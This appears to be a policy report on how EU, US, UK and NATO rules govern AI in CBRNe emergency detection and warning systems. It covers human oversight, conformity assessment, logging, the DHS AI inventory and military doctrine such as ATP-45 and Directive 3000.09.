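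Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and that word may turn out to be the article's most demanding. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't specify how many errors they have to catch, and experiments show that trained people can miss many. If a court took "effectively" seriously, a provider would need evidence that oversight works, such as results from tests with planted errors.

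### Using a system before its assessment

Providers must normally complete a conformity assessment, which checks a high-risk system against the Act's requirements, before they supply the system. Article 46 contains two exceptions for emergencies. A market surveillance authority can permit the use of a specific system for a limited time while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, health, the environment or key infrastructure. If there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system without this permission, but they must request it during or soon after use.

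The requirements still apply when the exception suspends the assessment. The authority can give permission only if it concludes that the system meets them. If it refuses, users must stop using the system at once and discard all results and outputs. That rule makes sense for a list of suspects but works badly in a chemical emergency. An evacuation that has already happened can't be undone, and investigators will need the output that led to it. The article doesn't specify whether the logs count as outputs, so guidance should make clear that investigators may keep a protected copy.

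The exception also saves less time than it may seem, because for the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself without an outside body. A civil protection agency could have its dispatch software assessed well before an emergency. For most products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, only the emergency exceptions in those laws apply.

### What changed in July 2026

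The amendment moved two dates and left a third alone.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| New systems with a use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Other existing systems have a grace period with no end date, and the duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the new rules start. The European Parliament and Council explain that the period covers a type and model, not a single unit. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a leak detector in November 2027, it can still sell identical units in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the detector is intended for use by public authorities, the 2030 deadline applies instead.

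The grace period gives companies a reason to leave a design unchanged. This fits the engineering advice to freeze a tested model, but it could also discourage a gas company from replacing a classifier it knows to be weak, because the better version would have to meet every requirement.

#### The new definition of a safety component

The old definition of a safety component covered a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not define "safety function". Under the amended Article 3(14), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control does not count. Article 6(1b) adds that AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. A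 law-firm note on Mondaq reports that, under the draft guidelines, only this definition applies for Article 6(1), even if a product law defines the term differently.

A program that adjusts the pressure in a gas network to save energy qualifies if a wrong setting could burst a pipe and endanger people, even if its provider calls it an efficiency tool. The case is less clear if a separate shutdown would normally prevent the burst. The provider could then argue that a failure of the program alone endangers nobody, although such a failure may make the shutdown necessary more often, as with the pump program at the chlorine plant. The final guidelines should address this common case.

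The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The change could affect a civilian version of a reconnaissance robot or a learned safety component in a pump.

#### The reasons and the objections

The European Parliament and Council, which adopted the amendment on a proposal from the Commission, say they did so mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that have to supervise the Act were late. Applying the duties on time, they say, would have raised costs unnecessarily. They changed the definition because the old one was unclear and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

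*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, rejects the whole amendment. It argues that guidance and properly funded authorities would have solved the problem, and that the delay leaves people without protection for longer. It also predicts that companies will rush systems onto the market before the deadline to benefit from the grace period. It accepts that the new definition's rule on dangerous failures is an important safeguard, but warns that companies may still describe risky systems as tools for efficiency or optimisation.

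The standards were missing, as the legislators say, and most still are. EDRi is also right about the incentive, which follows from the rule on identical copies. The 2030 deadline limits the damage for CBRNe systems used by fire services and civil protection agencies, because these are public bodies. The risk is greater for private gas, water and power companies, whose existing systems may never have to comply.

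EDRi also objects to a change to the public register. A provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption must still register its system, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons for claiming the exemption or the countries where it sells the system. If a provider considers its casualty display exempt from the triage rules, an outside expert would most want to check those reasons. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

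### How far current crisis tools fall short

In 2024, EENA described the duties as relatively light and often already in place. However, SAPEA found in December 2025 that many AI tools in use or on trial in crisis management do not fully meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

| Requirement | Gap that SAPEA observed |
|---|---|
| Risk management | No continuous risk assessment or monitoring after deployment |
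| Data quality | Training data often incomplete, biased or poorly documented |
| Transparency | Many models are black boxes that are hard to audit |
| Human oversight | Human in the loop not used consistently or tested under stress |
| Technical documentation | Often informal or proprietary, with no standard format |
| Conformity assessment | Not yet in place for most humanitarian and civil protection tools |

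The list is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how common each gap is. SAPEA deliberately didn't review individual products, and it doesn't say how many tools fail each requirement. The list also has no row for automatic logging, and its oversight row requires a human in the loop, which is stricter than Article 14.

A gap will become a breach only if the tool is high-risk. SAPEA's examples include damage assessment from satellite images and assistants that draft reports, and many of them would probably fall outside Annex III. The report is inconsistent on this point. It says that Annex III generally leaves out early warning, but its example about the 2021 floods in Germany says a supplier of early warnings and damage assessments would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission's later examples support the narrower reading of Annex III.

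The gaps still matter for tools that the law does not regulate. An evacuation planner with undocumented training data carries the same risk whether or not Annex III lists it. SAPEA suggests a common EU toolkit for crisis AI, with disaster-specific assessments before deployment and stress tests afterwards. A public buyer could require the results of such assessments and tests in a contract for a plume forecaster, whatever its legal class.

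### The missing standards

The Act describes its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, regulators presume that a system which follows it meets the requirements it covers. A provider can comply in other ways, but must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

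European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard arrived in October 2026. It is EN 18286, on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers how a provider organises its work, so a fire service can't use it to judge a dispatch system's log or screen.

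The standards that matter most for audit trails and oversight were still in development at that time:

| Subject | Standard | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent to national standards bodies for comment in May |
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in spring, not complete in June |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German consultation on the draft closed on 7 October |

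The first three parts of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) cover these subjects. Smith describes the logging part as the European counterpart of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970. In late 2025, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) listed June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. If that date holds, providers will have less than six months to apply the standard before the duties begin. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice by the German standards body, gives the consultation dates for the oversight part.

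These standards will be general. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency part as not specific to any sector, so that part is unlikely to specify how a provider should show a near tie between a nerve agent and a solvent. CBRNe agencies will probably need to add their own log fields and tests of human reviewers.

They may also struggle to influence the drafts. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had called for more openness in how the standards bodies do this work. Decisions about what counts as a sufficient log or effective oversight will affect the public as much as the wording of the Act does. Emergency services and independent safety experts therefore need to see the drafts while they can still change them.

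## Rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and armed forces

The main AI rules for American federal agencies come from a memorandum, not from a general law like the EU AI Act. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, set minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the President.

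M-25-21 still appears to be in force. In August 2026 the government's personnel office was still deciding which hiring tools need extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A December 2025 OMB memo adds to M-25-21 by requiring language models in federal agencies to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", as GovExec (2025) reported. A new contract clause on AI, which also adds to it, followed around the start of October 2026. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some people who had commented on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

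### What counts as high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Human oversight alone does not remove a system from this category. As in the EU, systems that follow only human-written rules fall outside the policy.

The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including emergency services, fire and life safety systems in buildings, safety-critical functions of infrastructure, and the transport, safety or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents. Radioactive material is not on the list, but a radiation detector could meet the general definition, which covers public safety. An official can decide that a listed use is not high-impact, but must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

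Much depends on what "principal basis" means. Suppose the railway station in the earlier example were under a federal building and its classifier named the chemical for an operator. The agency could argue that the classifier only supports the decision because the operator also checks the camera feed. That argument is fair if operators reject the classifier's bad advice, but weak if tests with planted errors show that they accept nearly all of its advice.

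The argument is weaker still for software that dismisses alarms. M-25-21 refers to risks from AI that "silently declines to take an action". When the portal-monitor software ERNIE clears a truck, its output is the only basis for letting the truck go, so on a plain reading this use is high-impact.

### Minimum practices, waivers and pilots

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and collect feedback. People affected by a decision should be able to appeal where appropriate. Agencies that can't see a supplier's code or data must test the product in other ways, for example by sending it queries and checking the answers.

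M-25-21 doesn't require a person to approve every action. According to a footnote, an AI safety mechanism may have to act immediately to prevent harm, which would make waiting for approval impracticable. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and is accountable for it. The EU's position is similar, as is the argument for closing the station's air ducts automatically.

The memorandum is much weaker on audit trails. It calls for proper documentation, and for monitoring that allows traceability "where possible", but it does not require an event log. Its only definition of traceability concerns an agency's ability to track and audit its datasets. An agency could therefore know exactly which spectra trained a classifier but have no record of when the classifier's advice reached the operator.

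The chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in size and duration, the officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible. Passengers can hardly opt out of a detector trial in a subway, so the limits on size and duration matter more there.

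Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or safely stop using the AI. Safely stopping a chemical classifier would mean keeping the fixed-rule detectors running.

### The public inventory

Most agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The 2025 lists from 56 agencies contain 3,611 uses, about twice as many as the previous year, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

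OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the questions that agencies answer about their AI uses. For each high-impact use in full operation, the agency states whether it has tested the system, assessed its impact, trained operators and provided a fail-safe. Most of these answers are multiple choice. None of the questions covers error rates or log contents, so readers can learn whether a system was tested but not how well it performed.

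Agencies may withhold details that the law protects from disclosure, but not to avoid embarrassment. If they keep a whole entry secret, they must still publish the number of requirements they have waived for it. This is a sensible compromise for detectors, because nobody can learn from a count of waivers where a sensor is or what it can miss.

DHS matters most here because it includes FEMA, CBP and the office that was buying new radiation portal monitors. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 were presumed high-impact, but DHS had decided that they did not qualify. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS's usual reason was that the tool only supported a decision.

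DHS updated the inventory in July, three months after the deadline for safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a traveller identity tool that CBP downgraded without giving a reason, deleting the safeguards it had declared. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" and also deleted its safeguard entries, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. An agency could treat a CBRNe detector the same way, although neither of these tools detects CBRNe hazards.

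Neither of these FedScoop reports mentions a CBRNe detector. The entry closest to emergency response is FLIR 280 HD, a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. DHS classified it as high-impact and had called it a pilot, a status that can exempt a tool from the minimum practices. The July version gave September 2024 as the start of operation and listed the tool as retired. FedScoop doesn't report any safeguards for it.

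In an undated GZERO Media interview, *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, the head of the DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office said it was using AI on "a couple of different detection platforms" and in biosurveillance. DHS could lawfully leave such a tool out of its public AI inventory if the tool is part of a national security system, is still in basic or applied research, or has details that DHS may withhold. A detector's absence from the inventory therefore doesn't prove that it has no AI.

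Auditors put some pressure on DHS that a public list of its AI uses can't. GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in an earlier DHS inventory was not AI, and that DHS did not check for such mistakes. In early 2025 the department's inspector general also concluded that DHS needed to do more to govern its AI, as Biometric Update reported.

DHS has its own AI directive, issued in January 2025, before M-25-21. CDO Magazine reports that the directive covers all AI in the department, including tools used by its intelligence staff, who are exempt from OMB's minimum practices. Its prohibited uses include improper profiling and unlawful large-scale surveillance. These bans protect people's rights but are of little help in judging whether a toxic-gas classifier works.

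### When agencies may delete AI records

The Federal Records Act fills part of the gap on logging. It requires agencies to keep adequate documentation of their decisions and allows them to destroy records only under an approved schedule. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, applies this law to prompts, outputs and audit trails. Whether an AI output is a federal record depends on the circumstances, such as whether officials relied on it in a decision or put it into an agency system.

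The guidance allows agencies to destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next record. This is reasonable for early drafts of a letter, but agencies should not treat a CBRNe classifier's scores as a draft of the incident report, which may list only chemical A when chemical B was a close second. Agencies should give these logs their own, longer retention period.

### State and local responders and private plants

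M-25-21 gives members of the public no rights and covers only federal agencies' own use of AI, including systems that contractors run on their behalf. It therefore does not cover a city's subway detectors or a private chlorine plant. It also does not bind the national laboratories that contractors operate for the government, such as Lawrence Livermore, which developed ERNIE. It does cover CBP's use of ERNIE. The NRC must follow the policy for its own AI, but the power companies it regulates need not.

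Private plants have older duties that apply whatever technology they use. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule covers workplaces with large amounts of listed hazardous chemicals. Before changing the equipment or technology of a covered process, the employer must record the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety. This would include replacing a fixed-rule shutdown with a machine-learning component.

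The employer must also investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, starting within 48 hours, and keep the report for five years. The rule covers near misses like the one at Salem, which the EU AI Act may not cover. The Environmental Protection Agency has a similar programme that also covers public waterworks storing enough chlorine to qualify.

State and local responders are the least regulated group at the federal level. Federal rules require an incident commander at a hazardous-materials emergency but do not set tests for the software that advises the commander. The federal government can add conditions to grants such as those for BioWatch, and states can pass their own AI laws. Without such conditions or laws, the purchase contract may be the only way to require logs and independent tests.

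### The United Kingdom

In a 2023 white paper, the British government left AI mainly to existing regulators, guided by principles such as safety, transparency and accountability. Safety law therefore matters more than AI policy for CBRNe systems.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. This means an employer has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In court, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A chemical company that can't reconstruct why its classifier missed a leak would find this difficult, so it has a reason to keep good logs even though the Act doesn't specify any.

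The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 add duties for sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their effects. Operators of the most hazardous sites must also test their emergency plans at least every three years and write a safety report. If a machine-learning component controls a shutdown valve, the operator has to justify relying on it in that report.

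Nuclear sites need a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licence conditions require the operator to control modifications according to their importance for safety and to keep operating records. ONR's existing powers are probably enough to stop an operator from using an AI system it can't justify.

None of these laws requires a person to approve each protective action. Compliance depends on whether the whole arrangement controls the risk, which allows automatic shutdown but leaves inspectors a lot to decide. Government departments have the same basic duties as private employers, but the Health and Safety Executive can't prosecute them and can only issue a formal censure.

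Central government departments, and many of the agencies that serve the public on their behalf, must also publish an algorithmic transparency record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The record describes what the tool does, who owns it, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what could go wrong.

The standard covers complex algorithms as well as AI, so it may apply to software that M-25-21 and the EU AI Act leave out. For example, the Met Office supplies fire services with plume forecasts for chemical incidents, and a tool that turned those forecasts into evacuation advice could need a record even if it used only physics equations and fixed rules.

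Departments can withhold information for reasons such as national security, defence or law enforcement. Local fire and police services are encouraged to publish records but don't have to, and private plants are outside the scheme. The duty comes from government policy, not statute, and departments were slow to follow it. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025.

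### How armed forces warn their units

The EU AI Act excludes tools for exclusively military use, and M-25-21 excludes national security systems. NATO countries nevertheless share a detailed procedure for CBRN warnings, called ATP-45. It works through six kinds of message:

| Message | Purpose |
|---|---|
| CBRN 1 | An observer's first report of what happened, where and when |
| CBRN 2 | An evaluated report, often combining several observations |
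| CBRN 3 | A warning of the predicted hazard area |
| CBRN 4 | Measurements from detectors and survey teams |
| CBRN 5 | The area that measurements show to be contaminated |
| CBRN 6 | A detailed account of the incident |

Suppose two units report a chemical attack a few minutes apart. Specialists at a CBRN centre decide whether the reports describe the same attack. If they do, the specialists give it one serial number and combine the details. They then draw the predicted hazard area and warn the units inside it. Each commander decides how the unit should respond, such as by putting on masks or moving. Survey measurements later replace the prediction.

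In the simplified procedure for chemical attacks, the hazard area is a circle around the release if the wind is light. In a stronger wind, it is a wedge that spreads 30 degrees to either side of the wind direction. Ten kilometres downwind, the wedge extends nearly 6 km to each side of its centre line, so it would still contain the plume's centre in the earlier example, where the wind direction was wrong by 20 degrees.

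A 60-degree wedge covers a sixth of a circle with the same radius, so it is a compromise between a single plume map and the circles that Japanese ministers drew around Fukushima. A more detailed procedure accounts for changing weather and the type of release.

Software such as the American Joint Warning and Reporting Network can do most of the routine work by preparing the messages, plotting the hazard area and identifying units at risk. This removes copying and drawing errors and saves minutes. People still have to judge doubtful reports, and commanders choose the protective measures.

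Most of this automation follows fixed rules, because the procedure prescribes the shapes. A learned component would probably be riskiest in matching reports. If it merged two attacks into one, units downwind of the second might get no warning. Splitting one attack into two would make other units put on protective suits needlessly, which is tiring and can be dangerous in hot weather.

The shared serial number gives ATP-45 a partial audit trail, because an investigator can use it to trace a warning back to the first observation. The messages alone would not show which software version drew the hazard area or when a commander saw it.

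### Traceability and responsibility in military AI

NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. People must remain clearly responsible for what an AI application does. Reviewers must be able to understand and check it, and users must be able to disengage it if it behaves unexpectedly. The principles are a political commitment and don't prescribe log fields, retention periods or error rates.

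The British Ministry of Defence turns similar principles into instructions in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. Defence staff must follow its first part, a directive that covers AI throughout defence, including support tools and warning systems. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams assess and document risks from design to disposal. More senior people decide on more serious risks.

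For report-matching software, that means somebody has to take responsibility for the risk of a missed warning before the software enters service, though that person doesn't have to approve every match. The directive is more useful than NATO's principles because it assigns duties to named people. However, it is enforced internally, so outsiders have little way to check its enforcement, and suppliers have to follow it only where their contracts require it.

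A June 2026 presidential directive pushed US national security agencies to adopt AI faster and called for closer partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026). Faster adoption may improve warnings, but it leaves less time for the long trials that rare hazards require.

### Where weapons rules begin

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and technology that the relevant staff can audit. Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

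The directive does not apply to an unarmed detector that warns soldiers to put on masks. If the same detector also tracked a drone suspected of carrying a chemical and passed the target to an automatic gun, the gun and the software that selected its target would fall under the directive. The mask warning would remain a protective measure.

This distinction exists because soldiers can take off their masks after a false alarm, but nobody can reverse a strike. A warning might also lead to the use of force indirectly, if a government retaliates after a mistaken report of a chemical attack. Commanders should therefore act on a quick warning to protect their troops, but need laboratory evidence and intelligence before they blame anyone for an attack.

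### The regimes compared

| Regime | Applies when | Human approval | Logging | Public disclosure | Main exemptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The use is high-risk | Rarely; oversight must be effective | Automatic; at least six months | Partly public register | Exclusively military or national security use | National authorities; fines |
| M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for a decision on rights or safety | Not for every action | No event log required | Inventory and waiver summaries | National security systems; approved pilots | OMB and auditors |
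| US process safety rule | A workplace has enough of a listed chemical | Not specified | Changes and incident reports | Little | Smaller quantities and some sites | Inspections; fines |
| UK safety law | Work creates a risk | Not specified | Depends on site and risk | Basic facts on major-hazard sites | No prosecution of government departments | Notices; prosecution |
| UK transparency record | A public-sector tool affects or deals with the public | Record describes oversight | None | Published record | Security and other legal grounds | Government policy |
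| NATO principles | Allies use AI in defence | Clear human responsibility | Traceability, no set fields | None | Left to each country | Each country |
| JSP 936 | UK defence uses AI | Depends on risk | Documentation throughout the system's life | None | Set within defence | Internal |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon has autonomous functions | Appropriate judgement over force | Technology must be auditable | None | Unarmed platforms; cyber tools | Senior review; internal |

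The safety laws for industrial plants are binding and let regulators impose penalties. M-25-21, JSP 936 and Directive 3000.09 bind the organisations they address, but a passenger harmed by a missed alarm could not sue under them. NATO's principles and the British transparency standard for local services are closer to advice. The EU's duties for high-risk systems are law but do not apply until December 2027.

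Several duties are untested in the CBRNe cases where they matter most. It is unclear whether OMB would treat a dismissed alarm as a decision, or order an agency to turn off a detector whose safeguards were late. DHS's July inventory is a poor sign for enforcement, since some entries no longer show their safeguards and FedScoop reports no penalty. British inspectors have stronger powers, but they must still decide how much evidence makes it reasonable to rely on a learned component for a hazard the site has never experienced.
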